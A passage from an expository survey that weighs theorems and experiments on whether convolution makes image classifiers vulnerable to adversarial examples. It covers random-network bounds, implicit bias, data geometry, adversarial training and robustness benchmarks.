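A network with average pooling can also avoid the fragile solution if it has biases. One filter can pass only the amount by which a pixel exceeds 1/2, another can pass only the amount by which it falls below −1/2, and the network can subtract the second filter's average from the first's. A change of length less than 1/2 can't dim the dot to 1/2 or darken any background pixel to −1/2, so it can't alter the label. The distance to the boundary is therefore 1/2 at any image size.

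| Rule for the two dots | Shift-invariant? | ℓ2 distance to the boundary, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the dot's own pixel | No | 1 |
| Brightest plus darkest pixel (max pooling) | Yes | 0.71 |
| Average pooling with biases of 1/2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Total brightness (average pooling, no biases, after training) | Yes | 0.036 |

So shift invariance reduces robustness on this task, but only from 1 to 0.71, for small and large images alike. The further drop to 0.036 comes from average pooling without biases and from the solution that training reaches. In the terms used for "inherent", this fragility is typical of one kind of trained network and avoidable within the convolutional family.

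The counterexample shows that a robust solution exists, but not that ordinary training would find one. The brightest-plus-darkest rule would also be useless on photographs, most of which contain both very bright and very dark pixels. However, practical networks normally have biases or something equivalent, so the theorem's restriction to bias-free networks is an important one.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) argues the opposite, that equivariance makes networks more robust. Equivariance means that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. Shift invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. The paper's first theorem concerns the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Under the paper's assumptions, the gradient of this difference has the same length at a transformed image as at the original, so an attacker gains nothing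 by shifting the picture first. This symmetry makes robustness equal across shifted copies, but that robustness can still be poor. The total-brightness rule also has the same gradient at every shift, and its boundary is only 0.036 away at each one.

### Networks with random weights

The dots example involves a specific task and a trained network. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, instead studied untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Their inputs have n positions with c numbers (channels) at each. (He writes d for c.) A colour photograph fed in pixel by pixel has c = 3. The network returns one number, whose sign gives the predicted class.

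Fix any input x₀ and draw the network at random. Daniely's first theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32) that either the output is exactly 0 or some input of the opposite class lies within a relative distance of

s × τ / √(c − 2).

Relative distance is the length of the change divided by the length of x₀. The parameter τ can be any positive number, and a larger τ gives more certainty but a looser bound. The factor s depends on x₀: it equals 1 if all positions hold the same channel pattern up to scale, and falls to about 1/√c or 1/√n, whichever is larger, if the patterns vary like random noise. Apart from s and τ, the distance is of order 1/√c.

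The proof starts from a symmetry. Applying the same rotation to the c channel values at every position of x₀ has the same effect on the first layer's output as rotating the layer's weights the opposite way. Standard random weights have no preferred direction, so the rotated weights are as likely as the original ones. Studying how a random network treats x₀ is therefore equivalent to studying how one fixed network treats a randomly rotated copy of x₀.

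That fixed network divides the rotated copies into positive and negative ones. Daniely uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about how little boundary a region of given size can have. In high dimensions, any region that contains a fair share of the rotations is close to almost all the others. On a sphere of radius 1, for example, the band within a height of 0.1 of the equator covers 10% of the surface in three dimensions but more than 99% in 1,000 dimensions. If the positive and negative copies both take up a fair share, nearly every copy is close to both groups, so a random copy is close to the boundary.

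The last step is to show that both groups are large enough. The first theorem assumes odd activation functions, such as tanh, for which σ(−t) = −σ(t). Flipping the sign of the input then flips the sign of the output. When c is even, flipping all the signs is a rotation, so the two groups are the same size. Only the first layer has to be convolutional, and the rest can be a layered network of any width and depth.

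ReLU isn't odd, so Daniely's second theorem needs more assumptions. All the layers are convolutional with independent Gaussian weights, and the last has no ReLU. The depth stays fixed while the number of channels, in the input and in each layer, grows faster than log(nc). The vector of channel values must also have the same length at every position. Under these conditions, he shows that with high probability each group contains at least a fraction 1/log c of the rotated copies, which is enough for a similar bound.

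The constants are large for ordinary images. The first theorem requires τ to be about 10.9 for 95% certainty. If s = 1, guaranteeing an adversarial example within 10% of the input's length then takes about 11,800 channels, although about 110 are enough if s is as small as possible and there are at least that many positions. Three colour channels don't meet the conditions of either theorem. Even if the formula applied to them, its limit on the size of the change would be more than six times the image's length.

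The theorem also gives no sign that convolution is worse than the alternative. A fully connected network is the case n = 1, where c counts every input value, and Daniely notes that his bound essentially matches the best known results for random fully connected networks. On an input with n × c values, the fully connected bound is of order 1/√(nc), which is at least as tight as the convolutional one. (These are upper limits on the distance, so they can't show which design is actually closer to its boundary.)

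Daniely's proof doesn't give an attack algorithm, whereas earlier work on fully connected networks showed that gradient methods find the adversarial examples. The proof also applies only to networks with random weights, which don't recognise anything yet, so it doesn't establish whether training moves their decision boundaries away from photographs.

### The frequencies that convolution favours

Other results compare how training affects convolutional and fully connected networks that can represent the same functions. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, removed the nonlinear units, so each network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With filters as wide as the input and a fully connected last layer, the convolutional network can produce any weighted sum, as the fully connected one can, so any difference in what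 they learn must come from training. The tendency of training to reach one solution among the many that fit the data is called implicit bias.

The difference is in the frequencies of the learned weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a row of numbers as a sum of waves. Low frequencies represent slow changes in brightness, and high frequencies represent fine detail. Gunasekar's team assumed that some linear classifier separates the training data, that training drives the loss towards zero, and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. They proved that a fully connected linear network of any depth then reaches the solution with the largest ℓ2 margin, which is the best possible result against ℓ2 attacks on the training images.

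A convolutional network with L layers instead tends towards weights β with a small value of

(|β̂₁|^p + |β̂₂|^p + … + |β̂_d|^p)^(1/p), where p = 2/L

and β̂ is the Fourier transform of β. This penalty favours weights made of few waves, and more strongly so in deeper networks.

The dots also illustrate this effect. In a row of four pixels with the white dot in the first, two different sets of weights both score the dot at 1. The "spike" (1, 0, 0, 0) uses only the dot's pixel, and its Fourier amplitudes are ½, ½, ½, ½. The "flat" weights (1, 1, 1, 1) add up the brightness of all four pixels, and their amplitudes are 2, 0, 0, 0.

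| Linear network | Spike: size of penalty | Flat: size of penalty | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | 1 | 2 | Spike |
| Convolutional, L = 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Convolutional, L = 3 | 4 | 2 | Flat |
| Convolutional, L = 4 | 8 | 2 | Flat |

The spike puts the image at distance 1 from the boundary, and the flat weights put it at 1/√4 = 0.5. With d pixels, the flat weights would give 1/√d, the same fragile rule as before, even though this network has no pooling and nothing makes it shift-invariant. But training may not reach the preferred weights. For three or more layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where no small adjustment gives a first-order improvement. The spike is also a stationary point, so training could lead to either, depending on the starting weights.

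Whether this bias makes convolution less robust depends on which norm limits the attack. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined Gunasekar's theorem with an older result that links small weights in one norm to robustness in its dual norm. They found that linear convolutional networks are more robust than fully connected ones under a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each frequency rather than to each pixel, but less robust under an ℓ2 budget.

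The penalty is the same for low and high frequencies. In the four-pixel example, the alternating weights (1, −1, 1, −1), which have the highest possible frequency, incur exactly the same penalty as the flat ones. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that the small filters of practical networks create a bias towards high frequencies.

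Their explanation uses the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a few frequencies. For example, averaging 30 neighbouring pixels removes nearly everything except slow changes, while averaging three still lets through a third of the fastest alternating wave. They prove that narrowing the filters of a linear convolutional network moves more of the learned weights' energy into high frequencies.

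The uncertainty principle alone doesn't establish that much. A three-pixel blur, for example, responds to high frequencies but more strongly to low ones. Small filters make fine detail available to the network, but whether the network relies on it should also depend on the training images. The experiments support this. In projected gradient descent attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the perturbations against networks with small filters had more high-frequency energy than those against fully connected networks. On MNIST, where high frequencies carry little useful information, the difference disappeared.

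A control experiment tested small filters without shared weights. It used a locally connected network, whose filters are the same size as a convolutional network's but have different weights at each position. Its perturbations had less high-frequency energy than the convolutional network's, especially in the deeper version, so the effect depends on shared weights as well as small filters.

The team also hid a high-frequency wave in each CIFAR-10 image that gave away the correct class. The wave repeats across the image, so a shared filter can pick it up everywhere. Linear models usually get about 41% of CIFAR-10 images right without such a signal. With it, a linear network with three layers of small filters reached 98.5%, compared with 54.7% for the locally connected version and 41.2% for the fully connected one. Hoffer's team found the reverse when they hid the label in a single pixel or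 in the average brightness.

Adversarial perturbations for vision transformers had lower frequencies than those for a ResNet of similar accuracy. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine them mostly without sliding filters, but their first layer still applies the same weights to every patch. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further.

None of these changes stopped the attacks, which succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of the images against each of the 18 networks that Ortega Caro and colleagues list, convolutional or not. Convolution changed the kind of perturbation that worked, but the success rates were too close to 100% to show whether any design was harder to fool.

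An input filter that blocked high frequencies would therefore remove part of what an ordinary attack adds to an image, but an attacker who knew about the filter could use other frequencies. Faghri and colleagues built an attack that controls the size of the change at each frequency. They used it to find both low-frequency and high-frequency adversarial perturbations for CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

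## Proofs of vulnerability that do not depend on convolution

Several mathematicians have looked for causes of adversarial vulnerability that convolutional networks share with other classifiers. Some of their theorems hold for every classifier under assumptions about the data alone. Others concern networks with random weights, trained networks or networks of a fixed size.

### Data that lie close to a boundary

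To illustrate the theorems about data, Bastounis and colleagues use points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where n is the number of pixel values. Points whose first coordinate is positive (the northern hemisphere) belong to class A, and the rest belong to class B. The classifier uses exactly this rule, so it is never wrong.

The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, and for a random point they all have the same average, so the square of the first coordinate averages 1/n. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. With k = √n, the square exceeds 1/√n with probability at most 1/√n. A point's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its first coordinate. For n = 150,528, √n is about 388, so at least 99.7% of the points are within √(1/388), or about 0.051, of the boundary. Two random points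 on the sphere, by comparison, are typically about 1.41 apart. The bound from Markov's inequality is loose, and a normal approximation puts 99.7% of the points within 0.008 of the boundary.

In this example, moving a point across the equator changes its correct class, so the classifier's new answer is right, whereas an altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) avoided this difficulty by placing the two classes on concentric spheres, so that a point moving along its own sphere never changes its correct class. As Bastounis and colleagues summarise the result, if a model misclassifies even a small fixed fraction of a sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n.

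Reducing the error rate barely increases the average distance from a point to the nearest error. That distance is largest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. Even then, on a sphere of radius 1 with n = 150,528, it is about 0.006 at an error rate of 1% and only 0.012 at an error rate of one in a million. To reach 0.1, the error rate would have to fall below one in 10³⁰⁰. The theorem does not apply to a model with no errors, and for these spheres a simple model can achieve this by classifying points by their distance from the centre.

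In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues proved for more general data that if a class isn't too concentrated, most of its points have a class boundary nearby. Fawzi and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion for data produced by applying a smooth function to Gaussian noise, and showed that one perturbation can fool several accurate classifiers.

If photographs met these assumptions, every image classifier would be vulnerable, whether or not it used convolution. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because the theorems also cover a classifier that labels each image as a person would. Most photographs would then be a tiny change away from one that people label differently, yet people don't change their label when a change is too small to see. So either photographs break the assumptions, or changes of the size in the theorems are visible in photographs.

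*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* argues that photographs do not satisfy the assumptions. They aren't spread evenly through the space of possible images, and neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so a higher-resolution picture should be easier to classify. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, makes the related point that the intrinsic dimension of natural images, the number of independent ways in which they vary, may be much smaller than the number of pixel values. If the intrinsic dimension were 100, a typical point in the hemisphere example would be about 0.1 from the boundary instead of 0.003.

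A small measurement also suggests that classes of photographs are far apart. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, took four photographs of English springer spaniels and found the closest photograph of an Afghan hound to each. The ℓ2 distances were between 161 and 198, but an attack of length about 5.8 was enough to make an ImageNet network classify a spaniel as an Afghan hound. Much of the distance must come from different backgrounds and poses, and a closer hound could exist outside the dataset. Still, the attack was so much shorter than these distances that it more likely crossed a misplaced network boundary than the true boundary between the breeds.

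### Why random noise seldom reveals the problem

One theorem about data, from *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), does explain something that practitioners see. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the two balls almost coincide. In one example, their centres are only 0.1 apart. The classifier's boundary lies halfway between the centres, which is the best possible rule if nothing more is known about the data.

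In two or three dimensions this classifier would be little better than guessing. In high dimensions, most points of a ball lie close to any given plane through its centre, so most points of each class stay on their own side of the cut. For points spread uniformly in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the theorems guarantee that the classifier is at least 98.9% accurate and that at least 98.9% of the points are within 0.1 of a point it gets wrong.

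A random push of up to the same length causes an error at most 4.2% of the time, because hardly any of it points towards the boundary. With 150,528 dimensions, even random pushes of up to 2.5, more than the width of a ball, cause an error at most about once in 4.7 million trials.

Sutton and colleagues checked this pattern on CIFAR-10 by training a small convolutional network for each of the 45 pairs of classes. Wherever an attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several sizes, up to ten times the ℓ2 length of the attack. Most had no effect, although the largest made the aeroplane in their example picture hard for a person to make out. Adding noise to the training images greatly reduced accuracy and gave little protection against attacks. A network that passes a test with random noise may therefore still be easy to attack. However, the two-ball model has the same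 weakness as the hemisphere, because it assumes that the true classes nearly touch.

### Gradients before training

The linear calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues left open how the average weight changes as images grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues answered this for networks that have not yet been trained. Software normally draws the starting weights at random, and gives the weights of a unit with n inputs a variance proportional to 1/n, so that signals neither explode nor die out on their way through the layers. A typical weight is then about 1/√n in size. An attacker who changes every pixel value by ε can move the unit's output by about

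n × ε × 1/√n = √n × ε.

The effect grows with √n, whereas it would grow with n if the average weight stayed fixed. For a 32 × 32 colour image √n is 55, and for a 224 × 224 one it is 388, so the same change per pixel has about seven times the effect on the larger image.

Deep networks follow the same rule. The gradient for one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if a ReLU along it is off. The signs are random, so when the gradient is squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel and only the squares of these products remain. The weights of a unit with k inputs have variance 2/k, and its ReLU is off about half the time, so each unit along a path multiplies the expected square by about 1/k.

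If we trace a path backwards from the output, picking one of the k inputs at random at every unit, the chance of following any particular path is the same product of 1/k's. The chances of all the paths add up to 1, so the squared gradients of all the pixels add up to about the same constant, regardless of how the units connect. A 3 × 3 filter over three colours has k = 27, so it has fewer but larger weights than a fully connected unit, and the two differences cancel. If every pixel has the same pattern of paths, each pixel's squared gradient is 1/n of the total, and its gradient is of order 1/√n. Convolutional networks meet this condition except near the edges of the image.

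The theorem covers any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, with or without strides. It doesn't cover residual connections. Average pooling reduces the gradients, because its weights are fixed and smaller than the random ones. It has the opposite effect on the trained networks in the example of the white and black dots, so conclusions from untrained networks may not carry over to trained ones.

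The growth here also depends on the choice of budget. It comes from allowing the same change to every pixel, which gives the attacker an ℓ2 budget that rises as √n. The gradient's ℓ2 length doesn't grow with n. Since the image's ℓ2 length also rises as √n, a fixed budget per pixel is a reasonable way to compare small and large images.

To find out what still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights and nearly the same structure at each size. The larger images contained no new information, so any change in vulnerability had to come from the networks. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but after ordinary training the gradients (added up over all pixel values) and the vulnerability still grew with √n, which increases eightfold from the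 smallest size to the largest.

Adversarial training slowed the growth with image size and, when strong enough, stopped it. Clean accuracy barely fell until the dependence on size had nearly disappeared. The growth is therefore typical of the usual starting weights and ordinary training, but it can be avoided. The theorem gives convolutional and fully connected networks the same rate of growth, so it doesn't support the claim that convolution increases vulnerability. However, the trained networks were all convolutional, so the experiments can't show whether a fully connected network would have kept the same growth after training.

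The team also noticed that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. They suggest that away from the training images, a network tends to return to the properties of its random starting weights.

Other theorems directly measure the distance from an image to the decision boundary of a random network. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a single random weight vector w of length 1 and an image x of length √n, both in n dimensions. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the output w·x is typically about 1 in size. Moving the image along w by a distance of about 1 therefore changes the sign of the output. For n = 150,528, that distance is about 1/388 of the image's length.

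*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) retraces the stages by which the proofs reached deeper networks. Daniely and Shacham (2020) required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) covered two-layer networks in general, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) covered a large family of ReLU networks of any constant depth. Mathematicians had therefore established the effect without convolution before Daniely proved the theorem on random convolutional networks. Like Daniely's, these theorems do not show whether training removes the fragility.

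### Training that prefers a fragile network

Vardi and colleagues proved that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. They illustrate the result with images that each have a single bright pixel, in a different place in each image. Suppose there are 10,000 training images of 10,000 pixels each, and the bright pixel has the value 100 while the others are 0. The class is + if the bright pixel is in the first half of the image and − otherwise.

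Two fully connected networks classify all of these images correctly. Each has one hidden unit per pixel. It adds the outputs of the units for the first half of the pixels and subtracts those for the second half. The networks differ only in their hidden units' weights and biases.

| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the unit for pixel value t | max(0, t/50 − 1) | max(0, t/100) |
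| Size of the score for each training image | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases, per unit | 2.0004 | 1.0001 |
| ℓ2 change that flips the label | at least 50 | 2.8 |

In the network with biases, a pixel has no effect until its value exceeds 50, so an attacker has to make a change of that size either to switch off the right unit or to switch on a wrong one. Without the biases, every unit is at the point of switching on, so the attacker can raise all 5,000 pixels in the wrong half by 0.04 each. Each of their units then outputs 0.0004. These outputs add up to 2, which lowers the score of a + image from 1 to −1. The ℓ2 length of this change is √5,000 × 0.04, or about 2.8.

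Ordinary training favours the second kind of solution. Once gradient descent with very small steps has classified every training image correctly under the usual logistic loss, the weights keep growing but their direction converges. Earlier theorems show that this direction is a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights and biases while every training image keeps a score of at least 1 for its own class. The network without biases meets this constraint with half the sum of squares. For a linear classifier, smaller weights under this constraint mean a larger distance to the boundary, but with a hidden layer they can mean a smaller one.

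The main theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks of any width that reach such a stationary point. It covers m training images, each of length √n, with a fair share in both classes. The images must overlap little, in the sense that

m ≤ (n + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two of them. The theorem then gives a single perturbation that flips the label of every training image, if the attacker adds it for one class and subtracts it for the other. Its direction is the sum of the images in one class minus the sum of those in the other, and its length is at most of order √(n/m). When m is proportional to n, the length doesn't grow with n at all, whereas a robust network exists whose distance to the boundary is proportional to √n.

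This perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on networks of any width and from any starting point, as long as training succeeds. That would explain why, in real networks, one perturbation often works on many images and adversarial examples often transfer to other networks.

Real training sets are far outside the theorem's limits. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, and many of the digits overlap heavily. Vardi and colleagues extend the proof to larger sets, but only if the lowest-scoring examples satisfy the same conditions. They also tested networks on random data with n input dimensions, for n between 100 and 1,000, and up to n^1.5 examples (about 31,600 for n = 1,000). The predicted perturbation still flipped all the lowest-scoring examples, which made up at least 92% of each set, and was much shorter than √n. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made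 almost no difference. The networks were fully connected, and the labels were random, so there was no pattern to learn.

Later work relaxes the conditions on the data. According to Gao and colleagues, *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to clustered data, but the cluster centres must still be nearly perpendicular. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that two-layer networks are also fragile when all the training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

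The result on subspaces suggests that ordinary training may not find a robust classifier, even if the low intrinsic dimension of photographs makes one possible. Each training step changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by a combination of training images. If all of these images lie in a subspace, the components of the weights perpendicular to it keep their random starting values, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. An attacker can then push an image out of the subspace, in directions where training has had no effect.

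Together, these theorems are the strongest theoretical support for calling vulnerability inherent in the "typical" sense, because they prove that training itself produces fragile networks even though a robust alternative exists. They also apply to networks without convolution.

### Networks of a fixed size

The robust network in the proof by Vardi and colleagues is impractical. It has a hidden unit for every training image, so it would need about 200 billion weights for the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. It also gives a score of 0 to any image unlike all of the training images. The proof shows that a robust solution exists for the training set, but a useful network also has to classify new images, and it may have to be much smaller.

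Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved a theorem about networks of fixed size. According to the survey by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, for any choice of depth and layer sizes there is a classification task with well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that size is vulnerable, although some network with more or wider layers is both accurate and stable on the same task.

A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with restrictions on its weights, so the first half of the theorem also covers convolutional networks with those layer sizes. For such a task, vulnerability is unavoidable at that size, but a larger network can avoid it. However, the task is constructed to defeat networks of a size chosen in advance, so the theorem doesn't show that the networks people use are too small for ImageNet.

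In a related theorem from 2023, Bastounis and others proved that, for some tasks, the same architecture has both robust and fragile networks with perfect accuracy, and their weights can be arbitrarily close. On such a task, test accuracy does not show which kind training has produced. Higham concludes from results of this sort that a designer who wants to avoid an inevitability theorem has to break at least one of its assumptions. Here the assumption to break is the fixed size, though the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will find the stable network once the size is large enough to allow it.

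### Is feature compression the root cause?

Gao and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call feature compression, meant to replace several of the others. Two classes usually differ in many ways at once, and the best possible classifier would use all of them. Feature compression occurs when a network relies on only a small part of the difference, so an attacker needs to change only that part.

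The main example has 2ⁿ inputs. Each is a sum of the same n random vectors, each with a plus or minus sign, and the sign of the last vector determines the class. Inputs from different classes are at least a fixed multiple of √n apart. A linear network that outputs exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other cannot use the other n − 1 vectors, so its output depends only on the part of the last vector that is perpendicular to all of them. That part typically has a length of about 1, however large n is, so an attacker can change the label with a perturbation of about this length. The network is then only about 1/√n as robust as a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training input.

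This example allows many more training inputs than the theorem by Vardi and colleagues, and lets those inputs overlap far more. But it assumes a linear network with exact outputs, and doesn't prove that training produces such a network. When the team trained 50 linear networks with n = 12, 20 reached perfect training accuracy, and 18 of those had weights pointing in roughly the predicted direction. On average, the attack on these 18 needed a perturbation 0.36 times the length of the last vector, compared with a predicted 0.33.

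The evidence for deep networks is weaker. Along a straight line between two photographs of different classes, the change in the network's score depends on the size of its gradient and the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line. Gao and colleagues attribute fragility more to a small cosine than to a large gradient. However, for three of the four pairs of dogs, the average cosine was between 0.002 and 0.004 in magnitude, while the attack needed a perturbation 6% to 7% as long as half the distance between the photographs. The angle alone would have predicted a perturbation about 20 to 30 times shorter.

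Their own prediction was much closer, within a factor of about two and a half for all four pairs, because it also accounted for the size of the gradient along the line. But the changes in score along a line add up to the difference in score between its two ends. The prediction is therefore close to that difference divided by the gradient at the first photograph, which is the estimate anyone would make from the near-linear behaviour of networks. Its success confirms that the linear approximation works, but provides little evidence about compression in particular.

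A small cosine is also normal for unrelated directions in high dimensions. In the example with one bright pixel per image, where the attack spreads over 5,000 pixels, the cosine of the angle between the attack's direction and the line to any image of the other class is also small, at 0.01. Feature compression describes that network correctly, but the network has this form because training favours small weights. For trained networks, then, compression looks more like a measure of fragility than its root cause. It isn't specific to convolution either, since the linear networks in the main example have no filters.

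## Experiments that keep the network and change its training

The theorems about trained networks suggest that ordinary training can find a fragile solution even when a robust one exists. Researchers can test this on real networks by training the same convolutional architecture in two ways and attacking both networks. If the architecture alone determined vulnerability, both would be equally easy to fool.

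### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed every image within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one min-max problem:

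minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

L is the loss on an image x with label y. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the designer's. In practice, each round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run several steps of PGD against the current network, to raise the loss as far as possible.
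3. Keep the correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Take the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the network has changed.

The third step treats the attack as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the worst attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the attack is the worst one. Networks with ReLUs and max pooling aren't smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the team relied on experiments to show that the method works.

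An invented example shows what the inner maximum changes. Suppose every image of class A has one pixel with the value 1 and 100 pixels with the value 0.2, and class B has the same values with minus signs. The classifier is a weighted sum, and the budget is ε = 0.3. One set of weights reads only the strong pixel, with a weight of 1. Another gives each faint pixel a weight of 0.1, so that both weight vectors have length 1. For an image of class A, with the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), the results are:

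| Weights | Clean score | Clean loss | Attacked score | Attacked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pixel only | 1 | 0.31 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 100 faint pixels | 2 | 0.13 | −1 | 1.31 |

With the same architecture, ordinary training favours the faint pixels over the strong one, and adversarial training does the reverse. The best weights of length 1 under ordinary training use all 101 pixels, but the attack defeats those too.

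In a deep network the attacker's problem is much harder, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, so the team conjectures that no attack using only gradients will do much better. There could still be a higher peak that is too narrow for PGD to find.

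The attack used in training has to be strong. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on single-step FGSM attacks resisted FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. Adding a class for fooling images to LeNet had failed in a similar way.

### One architecture, two results

For MNIST, Mądry's team used a small network with two convolutional layers, max pooling and a fully connected layer. The budget was 0.3, which allows visible changes to the image. For colour photographs, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists CIFAR-10 results for the same network, a WideResNet-28-10 (a widened ResNet with 28 layers), under ordinary and robust training. It tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

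| Network | Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 6.4% (FGSM) |
| Small MNIST network | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Adversarial | 98.8% | 95.6% (FGSM), 89.3% (strongest PGD) |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Robust | 89.05% | 66.44% |

The filters, weight sharing and pooling were the same within each pair, so they cannot explain the difference. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm (about eight brightness steps), it lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry's wide ResNet from 95.2% to 87.3%, and PGD still reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 45.8%.

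The architecture did matter in one respect, its size. The smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, learned to read digits under ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Larger versions of the same design became both accurate and robust. This fits the theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić on networks of a fixed size.

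### The best results and what they cost

The leaderboard's top entries are much better than these early networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones, and gives these figures for the most robust network in each category:

| Images | Budget | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
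| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The WideResNets are convolutional, and Swin-L is a vision transformer. All four entries use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, so not quite all of their robustness comes from adversarial training. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records were about two years old by July 2026.

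Smaller networks do less well. Among its comparisons, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network trained with an established method. The perturbation budget matters just as much. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an 18-layer network trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% that a network would score by predicting the same class for every image.

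Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of robust and ordinary networks with exactly the same architecture, wherever published figures allowed. Under the ℓ∞ budgets, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Under the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 4.0 points, but that budget is much tighter, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

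These averages are rough. The ordinary networks' accuracies come from papers and code libraries with different training recipes, and only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks had an exact match. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks also trained on extra data, which may hide part of the drop in accuracy.

### How far more data and computation can go

The best results used very large amounts of extra data and computation for such small images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, but the paper's WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, seven-eighths of them synthetic images from a generative model. Each training step ran a ten-step attack on every image, so it took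 about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

They chose the size of the network with a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs. These runs used WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights and between 5 million and 100 million images. For ideal synthetic data, the formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images and the other symbols are fitted constants. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large both become. For imperfect synthetic images, B and E also depend on how closely the images resemble real ones.

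According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of training it had received. A network with 79 million weights and the same computing budget reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher.

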